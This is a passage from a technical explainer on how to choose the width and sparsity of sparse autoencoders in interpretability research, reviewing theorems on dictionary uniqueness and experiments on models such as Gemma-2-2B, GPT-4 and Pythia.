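A narrow dictionary needs a lower L0 than a wide one, because it has fewer features to represent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this by training SAEs with only 25 latents on their fifty-feature data. Such an SAE should learn the 25 most common features, since they contribute most to the error. On average, 7.6 of these are present per input, compared with 11 of all fifty. (Like the 11, the 7.6 is about 11% higher than the stated firing probabilities imply.)

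With $k$ ranging from 1 to 20, the latents were most monosemantic near an L0 of 7.6, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was also lowest there. But even at this L0 the latents contained parts of the 25 rarer features. Minimizing $c_{\text{dec}}$ can therefore identify the best L0 for a dictionary that is too narrow, but it doesn't show whether the width is right.

A researcher therefore has to choose L0 and width together. For example, the L0 estimate of 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B comes from SAEs with 32,768 latents and may be too high for a dictionary of 4,096. The size of the discrepancy depends on how common the features missing from the smaller dictionary are. If they are all very rare, leaving them out hardly changes the number of features present.

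### Nested features have no safe width

Adding latents fixes hedging when the features are only correlated, but not when they are nested. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, an SAE with two latents has a latent available for each feature, but feature absorption then occurs, so the dictionary is wrong even with the correct number of latents.

Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption leaves the general latent's decoder direction correct but makes its encoder subtract the specific feature. Narrowing the dictionary reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, and widening it does the opposite.

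Chanin and colleagues try to make hedging and absorption cancel out in a Matryoshka SAE. Its first latents are also trained to reconstruct the input on their own, as a narrow dictionary, which causes hedging. Hedging adds the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption in the full dictionary subtracts it. A weight $\beta$ on the narrow dictionary's loss controls the balance between the two effects.

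They tested this on one general feature, present on 25% of inputs, and three specific features, each present on 15% of those inputs. With a weight of $\beta = 0.25$, the SAE learned a nearly perfect dictionary. When the three specific features occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of those inputs instead, no single weight suited all of them. At the best weight, 0.17, the general latent still absorbed the rarest feature slightly and hedged with the most common one.

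In one experiment on Gemma-2-2B, researchers nested five dictionaries, ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents, and gave each one about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This scored better on several benchmarks, including sparse probing, than either equal weights or an ordinary SAE. The method reduces the harm from choosing one width badly, but the researcher has to choose five widths and their weights.

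### Dead and duplicate latents

If a dictionary has more latents than the model has features, one might expect the extra latents to go unused. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model at the time. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any token in a sample of ten million.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
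|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The share of dead latents rose steeply, but the number of live ones also kept growing, so these SAEs had not run out of directions to learn. The share also depends heavily on training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they did nothing to prevent this. They then initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. With both measures, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. A large share of dead latents is therefore a sign of a training problem, and probably doesn't mean that the dictionary has more latents than there are features.

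Near-copies are no better a guide to when to stop enlarging the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examined the near-copies in one Gemma Scope SAE with about 262,000 latents. One latent in each pair was dead across more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or letters, and the paper has no explanation for this pattern.

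An SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, had a larger share of near-copies. This may be because its training penalized the sum of the latents' values. Replacing one latent of value 4 with two copies of value 2 changes neither the reconstruction nor that penalty. A penalty on the number of active latents would increase, so the number of copies depends on the penalty as well as on the width.

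### Scaling laws choose a width for a budget

A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, for how a network's loss falls as it gets more data, parameters or compute. Templeton and colleagues used one to choose the training length for their largest SAE. Training an SAE takes compute roughly proportional to its width times the number of training steps. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and steps and recorded which combination gave the lowest loss for each amount of compute. The best width grew as a power of the compute, somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

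This procedure gives a larger width for every larger budget, so it cannot determine how many features the model has. It also needs a measure of quality, for which Templeton and colleagues used the training loss with a fixed sparsity weight of 5. They chose it because low losses tended to go with interpretable latents, but write that they have little confidence that it is the best measure.

Gao and colleagues also fit a law of this kind, but call the approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. Comparing losses makes sense for language models because people use their predictions, but people use SAEs for their latents, not their reconstructions. A wider SAE can pass more information at the same L0, so it reaches a lower reconstruction error more easily, even if its latents are no better.

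"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" trained SAEs until the error stopped improving. The number of tokens this takes grows roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the width. Compute per token also grows with width, so doubling the width roughly triples the total compute. Larger language models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error with $k = 32$, so a width that suits a small model may be too small for a larger one.

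When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Missing features could explain the increase, but so could parts of the activations that no SAE of this kind can represent.

### A floor under the error

For TopK SAEs that had trained to convergence on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fit one formula to width $n$ and sparsity $k$. With their coefficients filled in, the normalized error is approximately

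$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean. The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens, and the second does not depend on width, so it is a floor on the error. The table shows the formula's results for three values of $k$. The last column is the factor by which the width must grow to halve the distance to the floor.

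| $k$ | Error at 16,384 latents | At 131,072 | At 1,048,576 | Floor | Growth in width to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 71 times |
| 128 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 23 times |
| 512 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 12 times |

The fitted curve approaches its error floor ever more slowly as the SAEs get wider but never reaches it, so the floor doesn't correspond to any particular number of latents. If the model had a finite number of features and the SAEs learned them one after another, the error would stop falling at a particular width.

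The limit on active latents could cause part of the floor, since the reconstruction of an input with more than $k$ features leaves some out however wide the dictionary is. But raising $k$ from 32 to 512 lowers the floor by only about a fifth, so the limit is unlikely to be the main cause. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations contain other structure, such as noise, that latents can hardly model.

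The floor cannot hold at every width. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could have a latent for every direction and reconstruct everything perfectly, although its dictionary would be useless. The formula gives that SAE an error of 0.27. Their noise explanation resolves the conflict, because if each latent has to cover its own region of a $d$-dimensional space, the error on noise falls roughly as $n^{-2/d}$. With 768 dimensions, as in GPT-2, a dictionary a thousand times wider would lower this error by only about 2%, so the error would seem to have reached a floor over any range researchers can test.

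### Rare features leave no natural end

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* explains why the error can keep falling smoothly. In its simplest model, each feature has strength 1 when present, the features are at right angles to each other, and each latent represents one feature. Each occurrence of a feature adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. The best dictionary of $N$ latents therefore represents the $N$ most common features, and each additional latent represents the next most common one.

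Suppose that the frequency of feature $i$, in order from the most common, follows a power law:

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

The part of the loss that more latents could remove then falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an unlimited supply of features, a dictionary of 1,000 latents misses 2.4% of all feature occurrences, one of 4,000 misses 1.2%, and one of 16,000 misses 0.6%. Each quadrupling halves the share missed, so no width stands out. Even if the number of features were finite, the error would show little sign of the limit before the dictionary reached it. A researcher could stop adding latents once the next one would add more than it saves on some measure, such as description length, but the width would then depend on how that measure is defined.

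If wider dictionaries only added rarer features, they should also keep the features of narrower ones. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, checked this informally for 22 safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's one-million-latent SAE. Only 7 reappeared in some related form in the 34-million-latent SAE. The count depends on which latents one considers related, and feature splitting could have replaced some of the others with narrower latents. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that larger SAEs learn the same features as smaller ones and only add rarer ones.

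The value of $\alpha$ also determines how much the best L0 changes with width. The paper estimates $\alpha$ by sorting the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the frequencies fall with slopes of -0.74 and -0.57 on logarithmic axes. The paper infers that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent corresponds to one feature. But its own formula gives a slope of $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes imply a negative $\alpha$, between about -0.43 and -0.26.

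With $\alpha = 0.5$, going from 16,000 to 32,000 latents would raise the average number of covered features per input by less than 0.2%, so the same L0 would suit both dictionaries, whereas with the measured slopes each doubling would raise that average by 20 to 35%. If those slopes reflect the true frequencies, an L0 that is right for one width is clearly wrong for a dictionary four times as wide. But the slopes may not reflect the true frequencies, because absorption, splitting and the researcher's choice of L0 all change how often latents fire.

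### Curved families of features

Feature manifolds, such as the circle on which the days of the week may lie, also complicate the choice of width, because an SAE can keep dividing them into smaller pieces. The paper demonstrates this by training SAEs on points from a circle. As the width grew from 4 to 8 to 24 latents, each latent covered a shorter arc, and the loss fell slightly each time. The loss leveled off only after the width reached dozens of latents.

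In a full dictionary, these latents compete with latents for rare features. Suppose the loss on feature $i$ falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when $n_i$ latents represent it. The total to minimize is

$$\sum_i p_i\, n_i^{-\beta} \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

At the minimum, one more latent must be worth the same wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

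If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents as $N$ grows, and the number of features with a latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide has latents for only five times as many features.

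A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, the most common feature was a manifold with a small $\beta$ and all the others were ordinary features. A dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features and used the rest to represent the manifold. Counting live latents would therefore overestimate the number of features by a factor of more than thirty.

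Whether this happens in practice depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither is known. For hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the paper measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. As a speculative alternative to estimating $\alpha$ from the Gemma Scope slopes, it takes values of 0.07 to 0.34 from language model scaling laws. With these values, manifolds would absorb most latents, whereas the negative $\alpha$ from the slopes would let the number of features keep up with the width.

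The slopes are weak evidence against the problem, however, because dividing up manifolds would also flatten the slopes. If $n_i$ latents share a feature equally and only one fires at a time, each fires on about $p_i / n_i$ of inputs. For $\beta = 0.05$, if one manifold is a thousand times more common than another, its latents would then fire only about 1.4 times as often. A shallow slope could therefore mean that rare features are plentiful or that the SAE has cut common manifolds into many pieces.

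Changing the shape of the data gives a better argument against the problem. On a hollow sphere, every point has the same strength. When the strength instead varied between 0.5 and 2, which the paper describes as more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, for both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. The SAEs had apparently learned one latent for each positive and each negative direction. If strength varies like this on the manifolds in language models, each manifold would use only a few latents, and the unending supply of rare features would be the main obstacle to finding a right width.

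### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that gives less weight to rarely used latents. They add up each latent's values over a sample of inputs and divide by the total for all latents. If $p_i$ is the share of latent $i$, the number of effective features is

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

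Four latents with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one has 70% of the total and the others have 10% each, $F$ is about 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the number of neurons the network would need to represent its features without interference. They divide it by the actual number of neurons to measure superposition. In small networks that represent 20 features with 5 neurons, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights.

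$F$ could help us choose a width only if it stayed the same as the dictionary grew. The formula doesn't ensure this, because if every latent split into two equally used ones, every share would halve and $F$ would double. $F$ can stay the same only if the SAE stops splitting features.

Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three small tasks, each to determine whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. They trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents. With a sparsity weight of 0.1 or more, the feature count leveled off as the dictionary grew, although a weight of 10 suppressed features altogether. With a weight of 0.01, the count kept rising over the whole range. They attribute the rise to feature splitting, which is reasonable because such simple tasks cannot need an unlimited number of features. But the absolute count depends on the SAE's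 settings, as they acknowledge, so a researcher would first have to know the right sparsity weight.

$F$ can level off even when there are more features to find. Suppose that latents have equal strength when active and that their frequencies follow the power law with $\alpha = 0.5$. As the number of features grows without limit, $F$ settles at about 25, because the rare features hardly affect it. With the shallower of the two Gemma Scope slopes, $F$ would keep growing, at about 62% of the width. The count therefore depends mostly on how evenly the SAE uses its latents. Bereska and colleagues note that a network might use 1,000 interpretable features and have an $F$ of only 50.

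Bereska and colleagues took their language-model results from published SAEs on Pythia-70m, all with 32,768 latents. At one layer, about 21,000 latents fired at least once. The paper's text gives 5,600 effective features for this layer, but a caption gives 10,000. Because the SAEs all had the same width, these results cannot show whether the effective feature count would hold steady as width changes in a language model. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count to compare networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal number of features.

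## Under what conditions is one dictionary uniquely best?

One dictionary is uniquely best if it reconstructs every activation exactly, its features occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths, and it is compared only with dictionaries that have no more directions and no more active latents than it does. Language models do not meet the first two conditions exactly. Experiments support the weaker claim that SAEs of different sizes share many of their directions.

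### Codes for a known dictionary

Even when a researcher knows the dictionary, an activation can have more than one sparse code. If the dictionary contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, the activation $f_1 + f_2$ is both a sum of two directions and a multiple of one. In *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries* (2003), David Donoho and Michael Elad showed that the code is unique if the directions overlap little and few of them are active. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. An activation then has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active directions if

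$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero coefficients, and the directions weighted by those coefficients would sum to zero. At most $2k - 1$ other directions would then have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Their coefficients are no larger in magnitude, and their cosines with it are at most $\mu$, so canceling it requires $(2k-1)\mu \ge 1$, which the bound rules out.

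With $\mu = 0.1$, codes with up to five active directions are unique. The bound is much too strict for SAEs. If the 32,768 directions of an SAE on Gemma-2-2B were random, the largest cosine between any two would be about 0.125, and the bound would cover at most four active latents. Even if the directions were spread as evenly as possible, the largest cosine would be at least 0.020, which limits the bound to 25 active latents. A single pair of near-copies with a cosine of 0.97, like those in some Gemma Scope SAEs, lowers the limit to one.

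A code can still be unique when the bound fails. It is enough that any $2k$ directions are linearly independent, which is called the spark condition. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions satisfy it for $k$ up to 1,152. But independent directions can come very close to canceling, and then a small error in the activation can change the code completely. Later theorems therefore use a stronger condition, the lower restricted isometry property. It requires that

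$$\|Dv\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$$

for some fixed $\gamma > 0$ and every $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero coefficients, where $D$ is the dictionary.

### Learning the dictionary as well

An SAE has to learn the dictionary and the codes together. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that the data determine both, up to the order and scale of the directions, if the original dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data include enough examples of every combination of $k$ directions. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs each data point from $k$ of its directions is then the original one, up to the same reordering and rescaling.

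The case of $k = 2$ shows why. Activations that contain $f_1$ and $f_2$ at varying strengths fill part of a plane, and those that contain $f_1$ and $f_3$ fill part of another. The two planes intersect along the line through $f_1$. A competing dictionary must cover each plane with two of its directions. It has no extra directions, so each direction must lie on a line where planes intersect.

Having $k + 1$ random examples of each combination of $k$ active directions is sufficient for uniqueness. That requires about 12.7 million examples for 50 directions with five active, and more than $10^{81}$ for 4,096 directions with 32 active. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but no theorem here guarantees it.

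The theorem also takes the number of directions and $k$ as given, so it cannot help in choosing them. The seven-latent dictionary described earlier, with one latent for each combination of three features, does not contradict the theorem, because it has a different width and $k$.

### Letting width and sparsity vary

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg compare dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that a model's representation $f(x)$ of an input $x$ is exactly

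$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

where $A$ has $M$ directions and $z(x)$ has at most $K$ nonzero strengths, none of them negative. The features must also occur in every combination of $K$, with strengths that vary freely enough to fill the space those features span. Suppose a competing dictionary $B$ has $M'$ directions, uses at most $K'$ of them per input, and also describes every input exactly. Both dictionaries must have the restricted isometry property. Then:

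$$K' \ge K, \qquad M' < M \;\Rightarrow\; K' \ge 2K$$

If $M' = M$ and $K' = K$, the two dictionaries are the same apart from the order of their directions. The table shows how this applies to a model with $M = 1{,}000$ and $K = 20$.

| Directions in the competitor | Most active at once | Exact competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 19 or fewer | None |
| 999 or fewer | 20 to 39 | None |
| 999 or fewer | 40 or more | Not ruled out |
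| 1,000 | 20 | Only the original |
| 1,001 or more | 20 | Only the original, plus latents that never fire |
| 1,000 or more | 21 or more | Not ruled out |

The paper does not state the fifth row, but it follows from the same proof.

The hardest part is to show that leaving out even one direction doubles the number of active latents. Suppose instead that $K'$ is below $2K$. The proof links each feature to the latents that the competitor uses to rebuild that feature alone, then proceeds as follows:

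1. Any $2K$ or fewer features are linearly independent, so together they need at least as many latents as there are features.
2. Any $K$ or fewer features occur together at all strengths, so a single set of $K'$ latents must serve them all. Together they therefore use at most $2K - 1$ latents.
3. A new lemma shows that these two facts about small groups imply that every group of features, however large, uses at least as many latents as it has members.
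4. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result about matching, each feature can then have a latent of its own. The competitor therefore has at least $M$ latents.

Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and have published computer-checked proofs. They also prove a bound for almost every choice of directions in $d$ dimensions, for competitors with more than $d$ directions:

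$$K' \ge 1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M - M'}{M}$$

With $d = 2{,}304$ and $M = 100{,}000$, a competing dictionary with 1% fewer directions needs at least 25 active directions, and one with 10% fewer needs at least 232. If the model fits the assumptions, a dictionary that is somewhat too narrow cannot describe it exactly with a sparse code.

### What the isometry condition excludes

The competitor must also have the restricted isometry property. Otherwise, a wider dictionary with the same $K$ could reconstruct every input without containing any of the features. Suppose there are three features at right angles, of which at most two are active at once. For each pair, the wider dictionary has the latents $f_i - 0.1 f_j$ and $f_j - 0.1 f_i$. These six latents reconstruct every input exactly with at most two active, and none of them matches a feature. The condition excludes this dictionary because the six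 latents span only three dimensions, so any four of them are linearly dependent.

The same condition often excludes dictionaries made of combinations. If a dictionary has latents for "blue square", "blue circle", "red square" and "red circle", each the sum of a color and a shape, then

$$(\text{blue square}) - (\text{blue circle}) - (\text{red square}) + (\text{red circle}) = 0$$

This breaks the condition whenever $K'$ is 2 or more. The theorem's strength therefore comes partly from an assumption about the competing dictionaries, and nothing in an SAE's training ensures that its dictionary satisfies that assumption.

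### Exact description, every combination and a known K

Exact description is the assumption that SAEs on language models most clearly violate. When the description is inexact, the correct dictionary can do worse than a mixed one, as it did in the fifty-feature data. This is consistent with the theorem, because neither dictionary described that data exactly.

The assumption about combinations requires features to occur in all combinations and to vary in strength. The first requirement rules out mutually exclusive features, such as the days of the week if each has its own direction, and nested features, such as "bird" and "animal". The second is needed because the seven-latent dictionary could be exact only when its features were either on or off.

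No language model with a limited input length strictly satisfies this assumption, because it has a finite number of possible inputs. A dictionary with one latent per activation can therefore reconstruct every activation exactly with $K' = 1$. This is the one-hot code that Ayonrinde and colleagues compared with an SAE. The theorem is more realistic when applied to competing dictionaries of limited width. A finite number of inputs is enough to rule out a competitor of a given width, but that number grows with the width.

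Finally, $K$ is the largest number of features on any input, whereas L0 is an average. In the earlier example of five independent features, each present on 40% of inputs, the true L0 is 2, but $K$ is 5 because about 1% of inputs contain all five. When all five latents may be active, mixed latents such as $f_1 - \varepsilon f_2$ and $f_2 - \varepsilon f_1$ also rebuild every input exactly, so knowing $K$ would not identify the correct dictionary here. In a real model, nobody knows $K$, and the reconstruction error never reaches zero, so it gives no clear sign of when $k$ has reached $K$.

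### Dictionaries with too few latents

Peng and colleagues also prove a theorem about SAEs that have fewer latents than the model has features and only approximate the activations. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, from the most common to the rarest, and let $T(m)$ be the total for the features after the first $m$:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

Suppose an SAE with $m$ latents and $k = K$ gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It then recovers every feature for which

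$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. A recovered feature has a latent that points in nearly the same direction and fires on nearly the same inputs. The theorem assumes that every input contains exactly $K$ features, that no feature always comes with another, and that the strengths vary. It no longer requires every combination to occur.

The guarantee covers few features. If prevalence follows a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-s}$ with $s$ above 1, the number of features covered grows only as $m^{1 - 1/s}$, where $m$ is the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, that is about 360 features for $s = 2$, or 0.3% of the dictionary, and about 50 for $s = 1.5$, both up to a constant factor. The slopes measured on Gemma Scope SAEs would put $s$ below 1, where the theorem gives no such guarantee.

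The constant $C$ is also enormous. For $K = 8$, following the steps of the proof gives a value above $10^{183}$. With $s = 2$, the most common feature is only about $m^2$ times as common as the first one left out. The theorem as proved therefore guarantees no features for any dictionary that anyone could train, unless the dictionary has a latent for every feature. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak and hope for stronger versions.

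The theorem's growth rate would give about 17 features for an SAE with 2,048 latents. In their simulations, with 4,096 features, a true $K$ of 8 and an exponent of 1.6, about 94 to 96% of latents had a match in every wider SAE, judged by when they fired. Matches between SAEs do not prove that either has found the true features, but the simulations suggest that training achieves much more than the proof shows.

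### Tests on two embedding models

The theorem predicts that SAEs of different widths will share the most common features. Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, with nine widths from 512 to 131,072, and raised $k$ from 32 to 128 as the width grew. They counted a direction as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every wider dictionary.

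About 70% of directions persisted at a width of 4,096. As a control, some of the smaller SAEs were retrained with $k = 128$ and compared with the same wider SAEs.

| Width | Original $k$ | Gemini, original $k$ | Gemini, $k = 128$ | Nemotron, original $k$ | Nemotron, $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

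These results suggest that wider dictionaries don't replace everything in narrower ones. At 32,768 latents, two Gemini SAEs that differed only in their random seed matched on 54.5% of directions, so changing the width loses only slightly more directions than retraining with a different seed.

But the experiment does not closely follow the theorem. If $K$ is a property of the model, every SAE should have the same $k$. In the main experiment $k$ quadruples, and the control still compares the narrow SAEs with $k = 128$ to some wider ones with $k = 64$. The choice of $k$ matters, because changing it from 32 to 128 at a width of 4,096 left 28% of the Gemini directions and 20% of the Nemotron directions without a match.

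A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient test of whether two latents represent the same feature. A latent that mixes two orthogonal features equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either one. Random directions in these spaces would almost never reach 0.7, so the matches are not due to chance, but they can include such mixed latents.

Peng and colleagues also compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text. Between 26 and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. However, eight of the ten pairs of collections shared some data, and PCA is an easy baseline to beat because a small change in the data can rotate components that explain nearly the same variance.

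More common latents were more likely to persist and to match across collections, as the theorem predicts. But common latents also get more training examples, so we would expect them to be more stable even if the model had no unique set of features.

### Parent features that disappear and return

A similar theorem for nested features predicts that a wide enough SAE will have latents for both a general "parent" feature and its more specific "children". Peng and colleagues tested this with the first letters of words, with cities and their countries and continents, and with the classification of species. On average, single latents detected every level best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072.

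In some cases, the parent disappeared at middle widths and came back. The table shows how often the best Gemini latent for "starts with a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

| Width and $k$ | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, $k = 32$ | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048, $k = 32$ | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072, $k = 128$ | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the direction for "a", an example of feature absorption. If wider dictionaries always undid this, researchers could fix absorption by adding latents.

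However, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same $k$ as the largest. So the parent seems to have been lost because $k$ was too low, and it probably returned because $k$ rose along with the width. Peng and colleagues similarly conclude that feature splitting may come mainly from too low a $k$, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's account of mixing. The return of parent features is therefore poor evidence for an effect of width alone.

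Sparsity and dictionary size interact. Suppose, for example, that every pet is a cat or a dog. With one latent for these three features, the best direction is mostly "pet" with some "cat" and "dog". With two, the SAE can use "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", and only one has to be active for each animal. With three, it can use "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but two have to be active for each animal. If $k$ leaves no room for a second active latent, adding a third latent to the dictionary does not give the SAE a separate "pet" latent. If the strengths of "pet" and "cat" never vary separately, the two combined latents are exact and the third is unnecessary.

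The theorem for nested features guarantees only that latents fire on the right inputs, not that they have the right directions. Let $p$ be the parent's direction with strength $s$, and $c$ the child's with strength $t$. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$s\,p + t\,c = (s + \lambda t)\,p + t\,(c - \lambda p)$$

The right side uses the same number of latents on the same inputs, but its child latent points along $c - \lambda p$. A negative $\lambda$ also works if the parent is always strong enough to keep $s + \lambda t$ positive. So exact reconstruction and sparsity don't determine the child's direction, even with the right number of latents and the right $k$.

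### Latents that break into parts

Earlier results seemed to show that SAEs do not find unique units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be divided further). They tested completeness by "stitching", or moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma-2-2B.

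Some of the larger SAE's latents lowered the smaller SAE's error when added to it, so they contained information it lacked. In GPT-2, most of these had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. Others repeated what the smaller SAE already represented and were useful only as replacements for its latents. Swapping them in generally lowered L0 because the larger SAE represented the same information with fewer active latents. Some replacements resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, as a "blue square" latent resembles both "blue" and "square".

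Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents of smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues conclude that choosing a dictionary size is subjective and advise trying several sizes for each task.

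The missing latents are consistent with the theory of atomic features, which also predicts that small dictionaries contain only the most common features. The composite latents are a more serious objection, because the theory predicts that latents of larger SAEs should be closer to single features. L0 may explain the difference. In the "blue square" example the larger dictionary has the lower L0, whereas Peng and colleagues raised $k$ as their dictionaries grew. They suspect that a low L0 also caused the clusters of related latents that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Applying a meta-SAE to dictionaries of several widths, each trained at several values of $k$, would test the L0 explanation.

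The decomposition of "Einstein" is also weaker evidence than it looks. Einstein was a scientist, so "Einstein" and "scientist" may be nested features. If $\lambda$ is negative in the equation above, an "Einstein" latent can include part of the "scientist" direction without changing the reconstruction or which latents fire. A meta-SAE would then find "scientist" inside it even if the model had a separate feature for Einstein.

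### Conditions on the combinations that occur

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two separately trained SAEs must agree, whether or not they find the model's own features. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if both its dictionary and its codes come out almost the same each time, up to order and sign. A stable dictionary is not enough, because some dictionaries allow several equally accurate codes. Their main theorem compares SAEs of the same width and $k$ under four conditions:

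1. Both SAEs rebuild almost every activation with a small error.
2. For any two inputs, the latents active on either one are close to being at right angles to one another.
3. Each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and any two latents sometimes fire on separate inputs that share none.
4. The strengths vary freely within each combination of active latents that occurs.

The difference between the two SAEs goes to zero as the error does. Unlike Peng and colleagues' first theorem, this one does not require every combination to occur. It still excludes nested features, because two inputs that share "bird" also share "animal".

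A researcher can measure the overlap between active latents on a trained SAE. For a set $S$ of latents, the measure that Nelson and colleagues use is equivalent to

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos^2(w_i, w_j)$$

where $i$ and $j$ range over the set. It resembles $c_{\text{dec}}$, but covers only latents that respond to the same input. In practice they take the $2k$ latents with the largest encoder values. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, $R$ would be about 0.10. An ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with $k = 40$ had an $R$ of 0.18, and one trained with a penalty on $R$ had 0.11, close to the random level.

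Nelson and colleagues also let latents take negative values and replaced the encoder with one that refines its code in five steps. The table compares pairs of SAEs trained with different seeds. The last column is the number of latents active in both SAEs, divided by the number active in at least one.

| Data and SAE | Error | Cosine of matched directions | Shared active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
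| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Synthetic, all changes | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M, negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Pythia-160M, negative values and penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-160M, all changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data with random directions, the modified SAEs agreed almost perfectly. TopK was at a disadvantage there because the true strengths could be negative, which a TopK latent cannot represent. On Pythia-160M, the SAE with all the changes had the lowest error but agreed no better than TopK. Adding the penalty on $R$ reduced agreement between the codes, although it brought the dictionary closer to the theorem's second condition.

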